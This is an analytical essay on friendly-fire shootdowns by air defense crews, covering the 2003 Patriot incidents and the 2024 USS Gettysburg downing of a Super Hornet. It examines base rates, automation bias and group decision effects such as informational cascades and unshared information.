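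The accounts also differ on what the operators were looking at. Central Command's summary describes an aircraft that they mistook for a missile. Hawley writes that no missile existed and that the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, searched for the supposed missile and found White's jet. If Hawley is right, White's transponder could have done little to correct the label, because the system was not tracking his aircraft.

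In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that two similar radars in the same operating mode can produce a false missile track when both are following the same aircraft. If this hypothesis applies here, the second battery's radar may have helped to create the missile track that its crew then seemed to confirm.

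The system's recent record may have been the best evidence against the label. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a witness named Riggs, who said Patriot operators had been seeing false ballistic missiles, some of which were friendly aircraft and some nothing at all. He described everyone in a command post staring at the screens when a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot.

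According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias. The Army's board reports are classified, so outsiders can't tell what information the director had in those seconds. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

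### Rare missiles and false labels

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports this as a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000 coalition flights, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,000 flights.

The rates differ so much because Iraqi missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with the 41,000 flights and found roughly 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units from several countries were watching, which made for millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Even a very small chance of error on each could produce a few shootdowns.

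To see how this affects a label, suppose the software recognizes every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile.

| Friendly aircraft | Enemy missiles | Aircraft labeled as missiles | Share of "missile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. A missile is 1,000 times as likely as an aircraft to be labeled a missile, so the label has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. With two missiles among 10,000 aircraft, the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 5,000 before the label and only 1 to 5 after it. An operator who knows that the software is right about 99.9 percent of aircraft may easily mistake that figure for the chance that a particular missile label is right, which is 17 percent. Reducing the error rate to one aircraft in 10,000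 would still leave one false label for every two correct ones.

The last row may describe the Tornado's case. The Defense Science Board's summary reports nine ballistic missiles and mentions no Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every target labeled as an anti-radiation missile during the war was mislabeled, no matter how good the software was.

The friendly-fire rate per engagement is therefore a poor measure of a system's quality. If Iraq had fired 90 ballistic missiles at defended areas, and Patriot had engaged them all and shot down two jets, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The 18 percent rate also excludes false labels that never led to a launch, so it doesn't measure how often crews rejected false labels.

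A crew should not apply the average odds for the whole war at every moment. If a separate sensor has just detected a missile launch toward the battery, the odds that a track is a missile are much higher than 1 to 5,000 even before the crew considers the system's label, and firing may be correct. The crew needs such information from outside its own radar, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had very little of it.

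### Where the belief came from

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and treated the track as a missile. The public findings on the Patriot cases describe nothing like the Vincennes, where an operator reported a descent while his console displayed a climb. If the Patriot crews had started with their own belief and reread the data to fit it, we would expect some report that contradicted the screen, or at least a reading that suggested the aircraft was not a threat and that they dismissed. The evidence better fits the other mechanism, in which the crew took their belief from the machine and did not test it enough.

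That mechanism is usually called automation bias, the term Hawley uses for these crews. The Army's training had encouraged it. Patriot's culture stressed "trusting the system without question", and users believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. The Army therefore had evidence that this much trust was unwarranted, but the crews' trust was fairly reasonable given what they had been taught. For that reason, Hawley places most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

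The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did test its belief that the track was a missile, by sending an IFF query. It got no reply, as it would have from a real missile. But friendly transponders often failed in that war, so the crew was wrong to treat the silence as confirmation. A less trusting crew with the same equipment could have waited for the flight path to change, but it might still have fired.

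Hawley's evidence is stronger on the Army as an institution than on what the operators were thinking. His team read inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people and watched Patriot training. Major General Michael Vane, who had requested the study, wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not reconstruct each operator's actions step by step. It also did not compare how crews responded to correct and incorrect labels, as a 2025 experiment with cadets did for AI advice. However, Hawley had warned about automated air defense in a 1992 paper, so he is less open to the charge of finding a bias only in hindsight.

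The causes of the Hornet shootdown are more mixed. The system labeled the aircraft a missile, but the batteries and the command center then strengthened each other's confidence, which is team convergence. The launch itself may have resulted from confusion about the system's mode. The order was only to get ready, and neither confirmation bias nor automation bias explains why it led to a launch.

These mechanisms call for different safeguards. On the Vincennes, a second person reading the altitude from a console would probably have caught the error, but a second person at the Patriot screen would have seen the same missile symbol. The simulator studies of Patriot officers are also of limited help here, because they varied the order of evidence that officers weighed for themselves, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado received a conclusion at the start.

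### What the Army and its allies changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest and most restrictive change. After the Hornet's loss, it took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Every shot then needed the Air Force's specific approval, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

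The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode 4, improving how the air picture was shared, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. An Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive went further, recommending that crews run the system manually and that commanders make every effort to avoid batteries operating alone. But automation had worked on ballistic missiles, the threat it was meant for. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened its defended areas, and the board counts eight successes and one probable success. The board expected later wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which would make both heavy automation more useful and mistaken identity more likely.

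Some units continued to keep launchers in standby to prevent automatic fire. The Army later gave them a control setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) and which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. If his account of the Hornet shootdown is correct, this setting would probably have prevented the launch, because bringing a launcher to ready would not have been enough to fire a missile.

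The Army also reconsidered the size of the crew. Two people in a van had been running engagements, and the Army now tested a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. A larger crew with more information might have recognized the Tornado, but it might also have taken longer. The Vincennes shootdown shows that a large crew can agree on a mistake. Hawley accepted that the center had not yet been shown to improve decisions or to work fast enough.

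The 2006 test of the center and new Patriot software could not show whether they helped. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the dropped or wrongly matched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had not met their performance goals in the training beforehand, so poor preparation may have hidden any benefit. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

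The Army's board of inquiry criticized the "rote drills" used in training and concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon. Instructors then added situations like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's labels, but got little more time to do so. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course built on deliberate practice with expert instructors, with positive results. According to Armed Forces Journal, units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had the several years needed to become proficient.

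The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. If ZG710's fault was already present after takeoff, the check would probably have revealed it before the aircraft entered Iraq, without taking any of the Patriot crew's time.

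Combat provides little evidence on whether any of this works, because Patriot did not fire again in the 2003 campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, early reports of a 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait disagreed on whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

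### Can vigilance be trained?

General Vane had asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 Hawley doubted that anyone could do this reliably. He still wanted longer and harder training, but was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. Sustained watching is tiring, and every uneventful day makes it harder to stay vigilant because it gives the operator another reason to trust the machine.

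Instructors can use simulators to rehearse the errors of 2003, but routine training does not reproduce the extreme situations in which an operator's judgment matters most. Hawley therefore regards some such mistakes as inevitable. He also names organizations that do stay wary for years, including air traffic control facilities and aircraft carrier deck crews. These are a partial counterexample, but controllers and deck crews do the work themselves, and it may be easier to stay alert doing that than watching a computer do it. Hawley relies on general research and his own long experience, and he offers no experiment comparing the vigilance of Patriot crews with and without better training.

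The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and fired within about a minute, so greater vigilance would probably not have saved the aircraft. The crew needed to know that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft as missiles. Training can teach this, and knowing it would have given them a reason to wait.

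## How crews come to agree on an identification

According to Hawley, the crews of two Patriot batteries and their command center agreed in April 2003 that there was a missile when none existed. On the Vincennes, four men came to believe that a climbing airliner was descending. A commander takes a report more seriously when several people make it, and he is right to do so if each of them has separate evidence.

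Crew members can also agree, and all report "hostile" to the captain, without separate evidence. They may all be looking at the same data, or repeating the first label someone spoke. One person may know facts that count against the label and not mention them. Junior members may go along with a senior officer against their own judgment.

### What five voices are worth

Suppose five operators each judge whether a track is hostile, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly three of them are right (20 percent), exactly four (41 percent) and all five (33 percent).

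Each operator is four times as likely to say "hostile" about a hostile track as about a harmless one. Five independent "hostile" calls therefore have a joint likelihood ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. If four operators repeat the first, the ratio is only 4. The table applies these ratios to a prior probability of 0.2 that the track is hostile, and adds a case in which two operators judge the track independently and three follow them.

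| Basis of five "hostile" calls | Likelihood ratio | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent readings | 1,024 | 0.996 |
| Two independent readings, three followers | 16 | 0.80 |
| One reading, four repeats | 4 | 0.50 |

Operators in a combat information center are rarely fully independent, because they depend on the same sensors. Suppose the sensor data point to the right identification 90 percent of the time, and each operator reads them correctly 87.5 percent of the time. Each operator is still right 80 percent of the time, counting the rare cases in which an operator misreads misleading data and so reaches the right identification. But the majority is now right only 89 percent of the time, and adding operators cannot raise that above 90 percent.

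Adelman found order effects in two-person Patriot teams, which suggests that a partner who has seen the same reports in the same order is open to the same error. The partner may still help, since an order effect can be smaller in pairs than in individuals, even if it doesn't disappear.

### Repeating the first label

Operators on an internal net speak one after another, so most hear somebody else's label before giving their own. Sensible people in this position can all end up wrong through an informational cascade. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* as a situation in which a person who has watched others act does best to copy them, whatever his own information suggests.

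In this example, the same five operators assess a track that is equally likely to be hostile or an airliner at the start. Each has a private reading that is right 80 percent of the time, but announces only a label. An operator who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by his own reading.

1. The first operator has a hostile reading and says "hostile".
2. The second also has a hostile reading and says "hostile".
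3. The third has a reading that suggests an airliner. He can work out that the other two had hostile readings, so his odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4, which is a probability of 0.8. He says "hostile".
4. The fourth realizes that the third would have said "hostile" whatever his reading was, and so learns nothing from him. He is in the same position as the third operator and also says "hostile". So does the fifth.

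If the last three operators all had airliner readings, the probability of an attacker given all five readings would be only 0.2, but the captain would still hear five "hostile" calls.

No operator in this example is biased or afraid to speak up, so a unanimous mistake does not by itself show that a crew was biased or afraid. The fifth operator is wrong 7.3 percent of the time, only modestly more often than a majority of five independent judges, which is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. Adding more operators to the line would help little, because the error rate never falls below about 5.9 percent, whereas a majority of many independent judges would almost never be wrong.

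The larger danger is overconfidence. Because a cascade rests on so few readings, new evidence that everyone can see may quickly overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behavior can be fragile. In the example, a report 20 times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker would outweigh the two hostile readings and lower the probability of an attacker to 0.44. But a captain who counted the five calls as independent would still put it at 0.98.

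A cascade can occur only when operators pass on their conclusions without the readings behind them. If the third operator had said "climbing through 9,000 feet", the fourth could have weighed that reading along with his own. This is one reason to doubt that a pure cascade explains what happened on the Vincennes, where the coordinator called out altitudes and ranges as well as a label.

Stating a label early may also make people listen less well. Palmquist, summarizing research on hiring discussions for the magazine *strategy+business*, reports that groups more readily identified the best candidate when members kept quiet about their favorites. People who had voiced a preference made less use of what others told them afterward. According to the researchers, 90 percent of group discussions open with members' preferences. They advise managers to have people hold their opinions until the end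 of a meeting, but this is much harder for an operator who thinks he sees an attacking fighter.

### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read all the information, and 83 percent of those groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two students read the same two. The four students together still had all the information, and the instructions warned them that other members might know things they didn't. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

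Discussion did not correct the error. Where the partial descriptions favored B, 61 percent of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent afterward. Each of the seven groups that chose A despite the partial descriptions had started with at least two members who favored him. After the discussion, students remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone had known from the start, but not significantly more of his bad points.

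Stasser and Titus attribute this to two tendencies. People bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members of a crew comes up 83 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. The researchers had also expected groups split between B and C to search more widely and discover A's merits, but disagreement alone did not lead them to do so.

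The same thing can happen with the numbers from the first section's worked example. All five operators have heard about the military IFF reply, which raises the probability of an attacker from 0.2 to 0.6. Only one operator knows that the track is climbing, and his estimate is 0.16. Only one other knows about the civilian code, and his estimate is 0.27. With a firing threshold of 0.2, four of the five would recommend firing. If those two shared what they know, everyone's estimate would be 0.045.

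A second experiment suggests that discussing what everyone already knows does little to improve a decision. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about the facts they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

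Cascades and unshared facts seem to call for opposite remedies. Keeping operators from hearing one another prevents cascades, but it also keeps them from pooling what they know. Announcing readings before labels helps with both problems, though it takes some extra time on the net and somebody still has to combine the readings. A display can combine some of them, as the Navy's prototype did for height and IFF replies.

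### Looking for more support

After a crew agrees on an identification, it still has to choose what to check next. *Biased information search in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues, 2000) reports three experiments, one of them with managers, in which groups preferred information that supported their provisional decision. The preference was stronger when more members had favored the same option before they met. Unanimous groups were more one-sided than their members' separate choices would predict, and mixed groups were less so. Discussion among people who already agreed therefore made the search more one-sided, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed to greater commitment and confidence.

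Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, repeated the test with trainee sergeants at a German naval college. Each of 44 groups of three agreed on whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army. The groups could then request any of ten expert articles, five on each side. On average, they requested 2.3 that supported their view and 0.9 that opposed it. Nearly half of the groups expected to have to refute opposing arguments, so the opposing articles would have been more useful to them, but their requests were no more balanced than those of the other groups.

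Confidence seems to explain this. Half of the sergeants' groups had rated their certainty at 10 out of 10, and in a parallel experiment, less certain student groups did adapt their search to the task. In a further experiment, Kerschreiter and colleagues had students list reasons why they were or were not qualified to judge, which raised or lowered their confidence. Among groups that expected to refute opposing arguments, the confident ones requested 2.1 more supporting than opposing articles, while the less confident ones requested slightly more opposing than supporting, though there were only eight groups of each kind. Average certainty was 8.7 out of 10 in the high-confidence condition and 7.4 in the low-confidence condition, so a fairly small difference in certainty went with a large difference in which articles groups requested.

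Choosing articles about conscription differs greatly from choosing which reading to take on a radar track, because an operator can query a transponder in seconds without knowing which identification the answer will support. The Vincennes coordinator was right to query the airliner a second time, but he gave too little weight to the civilian reply.

A closer military parallel comes from Singapore, where the armed forces were studying networked command posts. Chia (2005), in *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams*, tested 48 officers, most of them majors, in teams of four. Each officer had a laptop showing enemy tanks on a map of 64 squares, with a story that implied there were no others. The team had one last drone flight, which could photograph ten squares, before deciding whether to attack or pull back. Each officer planned the flight alone, and then the team agreed on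 a joint plan. Chia scored plans from +10, for photographing only the known tanks, to −10, for looking only for tanks not yet seen.

Individual plans averaged 3.8, and more than 6 when the known tanks were close. Chia calls this confirmation bias and treats closeness as a stand-in for stress. But a commander has good reason to watch the tanks that can hit him soonest, and the scenario had no correct answer to judge the plans against. With no special display, teams settled about midway between their most and least one-sided members, so discussion neither increased nor corrected the one-sidedness. This is compatible with the German results because many of Chia's teams contained officers with opposite views.

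Chia also tried showing teams how their individual plans compared. In a trial run, displaying the differences focused discussions, but members then talked only about those differences and neglected their separate reasons for choosing the squares they had all picked. In an air defense crew, the equivalent would be four officers who all say "hostile" and never discover that two of them are relying on a report the others know to be false. Later versions of the display seemed to shift the teams' plans, but Chia accepted a one-in-four risk of a chance result, rather than the usual one in twenty.

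### Rank and forceful voices

A captain can overrule everyone in the room, and a junior operator who wrongly contradicts him risks a reprimand. But people may also go along with a superior because they think he has better information. Carlson of the USS Sides kept his doubts to himself because he thought the Vincennes had better radar, which would have been a fair reason if the radar had been the source of the error. A crew needs its juniors to provide backup by speaking up when they see a mistake. Navy investigators found this backup missing on the USS Gettysburg in 2024.

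On the Vincennes, an enlisted coordinator took the lead and an officer's suggestion that the aircraft was commercial changed nothing, so rank did not determine who had influence. Chia noticed a similar pattern in the pilot runs, where dominant members swayed their teams although the officers were nearly equal in rank. Persistence and certainty can give a person influence that his rank does not, but Adams-White's results suggest that an operator's certainty only roughly indicates whether he is right.

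In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested whether groups make less biased foreign policy choices than individuals. The groups were just as biased, and it made no significant difference whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals. More diverse groups did no better. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

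Groups of equals did not do noticeably better, which suggests that hierarchy was not the main source of error. However, one of the biases was a tendency to take greater risks after a setback. This bias affects choices under risk, as does the framing effect that Perrin did not find in Navy officers, so it provides little evidence about whether a junior operator will correct a misread height.

Subordinates can influence decisions even in a steep hierarchy. Kertzer (2022) analyzed 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The advisers' leanings on the use of force affected what the country did, even though the president had the final say. A captain's advisers can similarly help him avoid a mistake or persuade him to make one.

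### The case for agreement, and groupthink

A crew could not fight if its members never agreed on an identification. In the first section's example, a crew has about 61 seconds from detection to launch an interceptor against a missile. If five operators take turns explaining their judgments for four seconds each, they use about a third of that time. The officers who point the radars, warn the aircraft and prepare the missiles also have to work on the same track with the same identification.

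A shared mental model is a common understanding of the task and of each member's part in it. It lets an operator report the height of a track before the captain asks, and fighter pilots rely on it when they have no time to talk. In a study of simulated air combat, Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris found a curved relationship between how much pilots talked about the situation and how well they shared an understanding of it, so more talk did not bring a steady gain. Crew members who agree on whose job it is to report the height can still disagree or be unsure about what the aircraft is.

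Groups correct individuals in some conditions. When all the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment had the full descriptions of the candidates, 67 percent preferred the best candidate before the discussion, and 83 percent of the groups chose him. But a group of four that picked its members' most popular candidate, breaking ties at random, would have chosen him about 82 percent of the time. Most of the gain may therefore have come from adopting the most popular choice, which works only if most members start out right.

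The best-known theory of bad agreement is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. In his account, members of a close-knit group under pressure want unanimity so much that they suppress their doubts and stop examining alternatives. The evidence is mixed. In 1998, a journal issue marking the theory's first 25 years included Esser's review, *Alive and well after 25 years*, and an article by Fuller that called the theory "organizational tonypandy", a term for a historical myth that people keep repeating. Chia considered studying groupthink in the Singapore experiments but dropped it because researchers still disputed whether it existed.

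The experiments on unshared information are another reason for caution, because the groups that decided badly were students with little loyalty to one another and nothing at stake. Familiarity may even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups containing people who knew each other were more likely than groups of strangers to name the right suspect when each member held unique clues, but strangers did better when everyone had all the clues. On the Vincennes, the coordinator distrusted the officer beside him, so too much harmony is an unlikely explanation for the crew's problem.

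### From students to Patriot teams

These effects could be larger or smaller in a crew at sea than in the student groups. An air defense crew has one operator assigned to IFF and another to radar emissions, and everyone knows whom to ask, so unshared facts should be less of a problem than they were for students with no fixed roles and no practice at reporting to one another. But the students had time to talk, no battle noise and no captain, so a crew in combat may share less than they did.

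Experience does not seem to remove the effects. Managers and naval trainees, as well as students, preferred supporting information, and pairs of Patriot officers showed order effects. Trained crews could therefore plausibly reach bad agreements in the same ways. The experiments do not show how often that happens, or how large the effects are when a crew has to decide within a minute from a column of numbers.

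The most direct test used Patriot teams. In *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998) expected that training teams to communicate would improve their identification of aircraft. The training sometimes improved communication but not performance. The number of hours a team had worked together improved both the most, but only on the kind of task that Patriot teams routinely practice. Time together gave no measurable advantage on the rarer and more demanding task in which information about an unknown aircraft conflicts, which Adelman and colleagues compare to the situation on the Vincennes.

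## The USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The first shot destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. In December 2025, the Navy released a redacted, 152-page investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes in detail. The investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, but also found that people elsewhere in the force had enough information to stop him.

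### A night of real attacks

The Gettysburg was part of a strike group led by the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had come to protect shipping from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser commanded the group's air and missile defense, while officers on the carrier controlled its fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the night from the investigation and considers this division of control one of the causes.

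Times are in Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind local time. Fighters assigned to defend the group took off at 16:49 on 21 December, and aircraft left for the group's first strike on Houthi positions at 18:17. Four minutes later, a radar plane reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. The plane was tracking eight more threats by about 20:03. The cruiser's crew had not expected the Houthis to respond so soon. The air wing reassigned some of the strike jets to defense. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so he called his superiors to voice concern. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones.

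All the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51, but some defensive fighters, the Super Hornets that refueled them and the radar plane were still in the air. At 23:23 the Gettysburg detected two approaching tracks. About a minute later the ship announced by radio that it was engaging a track, and fired in what the captain considered self-defense. It fired at the second track about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both shots slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26. Shukla names the captain, the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for air defense as involved in the decision.

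The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, until the missile turned toward them. The second jet was five miles behind the first. Its pilot sped up and maneuvered, and the missile missed the jet, passing one or two plane lengths behind it. The Gettysburg had not warned its own helicopter either, which was approaching the ship's deck at the time of the first launch.

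### Where the evidence was lost

Several systems should have identified the jets as friendly. Besides answering IFF queries, a Super Hornet can report its own identity and position over Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft. The Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft, so one ship can use what another detects.

| Evidence that the jets were friendly | Where it was lost |
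|---|---|
| Replies to encrypted IFF queries | The ship's IFF system failed intermittently, and the operators on watch did not know |
| The jets' own position reports | The ship's Link 16 connection was unreliable |
| Shared radar measurements | The ship had known problems with the sharing system |
| A continuous track of each jet | The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land the helicopter, and the radar plane's radar was faulty |
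| The carrier's flight plan | Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| The first jet's radio check-in | The pilot made it to the carrier's approach controllers |
| Friendly symbols on the strike group's display | The staff gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes |
| Calls to cease fire | The cruiser's crew ignored them or did not hear them |

Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day during the previous week. In the five hours before the shootdown, the crew reset the system five times without telling the strike group, whose standing orders called for fully working IFF on every ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several kinds of fault, including old replies that stayed on the screen and new encrypted replies that did not appear. The watch then changed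 while aircraft were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the malfunction, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

Link 16's role is harder to assess. Air Force Times reports an outage from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone can't explain why the position reports were missing at 23:23. But the investigators also listed a problem with those reports among the ship's deficiencies.

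Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives another explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed informants. By his account, the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16, and faults in the ship's software delayed position reports, encrypted IFF replies and reports of radar emissions. He adds that the ship automatically queries a target before firing a missile and cannot fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. If the software was delaying those replies, this last check would have failed for the same reason as the earlier ones.

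The Gettysburg's crew lacked information about the carrier's flight plan for reasons unrelated to software. The ship took no part in planning the strike, and its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which the carrier and cruiser would hand over responsibility for a target. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the plan was "not well understood on Gettysburg", including how and when aircraft would return.

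### Two false beliefs

The crew could have been almost certain that the tracks were missiles without weighing any evidence unfairly, because it believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF was working. Suppose that a crew expecting aircraft to return gives an approaching track a 0.1 probability of being a missile, while a crew that thinks everyone has landed gives it 0.8. A missile never answers an IFF query. A friendly jet fails to answer one time in 20 if the equipment is sound and half the time if it is failing. After an unanswered query, the probability of a missile is:

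| | Aircraft are still returning | All aircraft have landed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF is working | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| IFF is failing | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the two mistakes reinforce each other. With a firing threshold of 0.2, a crew holds fire only if it is right about both facts. So a warning about the IFF fault might not have saved the jet if the crew still believed everyone had landed.

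The threshold for firing on the Gettysburg may have been below 0.2, since a missile could kill many sailors and a Super Hornet carries two people with ejection seats. Eyer writes that the warning status that night required ships to shoot down anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Under such an order, 0.18 might also have been enough to fire. If there was time, it would then have been better to ask the carrier whether it had aircraft on approach, since its controllers knew about at least the first jet.

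### What the investigators meant

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". They added that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The phrase doesn't explain why he understood the situation poorly. Nobody may have given him the facts, or he may have disregarded them, and only the second would suggest bias.

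"Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when someone else is making a mistake. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the central finding that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This implies that people outside the cruiser also failed to provide backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions a lack of forceful backup only "on the cruiser". It also cites poor cohesion across the group and too little training together.

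The carrier's staff had the clearest opportunity to stop the firing. At 23:25, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

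The investigators also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard if he had only the time between launches, about 40 seconds, and the published times do not show whether anyone on the carrier noticed the friendly symbols before the second launch. The rest of the five minutes is much harder to excuse, because the Gettysburg had another friendly aircraft targeted. Press accounts do not explain why its crew held fire on that aircraft.

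The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless a superior overrules him. This saves time, but a superior who is unsure and stays silent allows the launch. Shukla argues that the arrangement suits a force whose systems are all working, and that this group, with its faulty IFF and data links, needed tighter procedures.

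The investigators wrote that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. This is a stricter test than whether his decision followed from what he believed. They counted the condition of his ship's equipment and the skill of its crews against him, because he could have understood and reduced both problems. On that basis, they called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". A captain can fail this test even if he reasoned correctly from the reports he received, so the finding does not by itself show that his judgment was biased.

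The test could also be unfair if investigators counted facts that the captain had no practical way of learning in time. The Washington Times quotes them as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but does not list them. Some facts, such as the IFF failures and the return plan, were available hours earlier, so he could have asked about them before any track appeared. A friendly symbol that only the carrier's staff noticed at 23:25 is much weaker grounds for criticizing him.

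### Expectation and confirmation bias

The investigation names expectation as a cause. Air Force Times quotes it as citing "expectation and false belief", meaning the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. This is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias, because the crew appears to have treated the lack of a friendly signal as meaningful without knowing that the equipment often failed to show one. The assumption was understandable for an operator who had just come on watch and heard nothing about the fault, but the ship had logged many failures.

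None of the press accounts quotes a finding of confirmation bias. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation, a broad phrase that could include tiredness or fear. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, so readers can't tell from the public version whether the investigators considered confirmation bias.

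The crew had spent hours looking for missiles and fired at the second track soon after the first, so a psychologist could reasonably suspect that it carried the identification over from one to the other. Three days after the shootdown, Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) drew a similar inference. It compared the Gettysburg with the American F-15s whose pilots shot down friendly aircraft over northern Iraq, and suggested that "expectation bias" had primed both crews to see threats. Nobody had published any findings by then, so the inference rested on the outcome and the resemblance between the two incidents.

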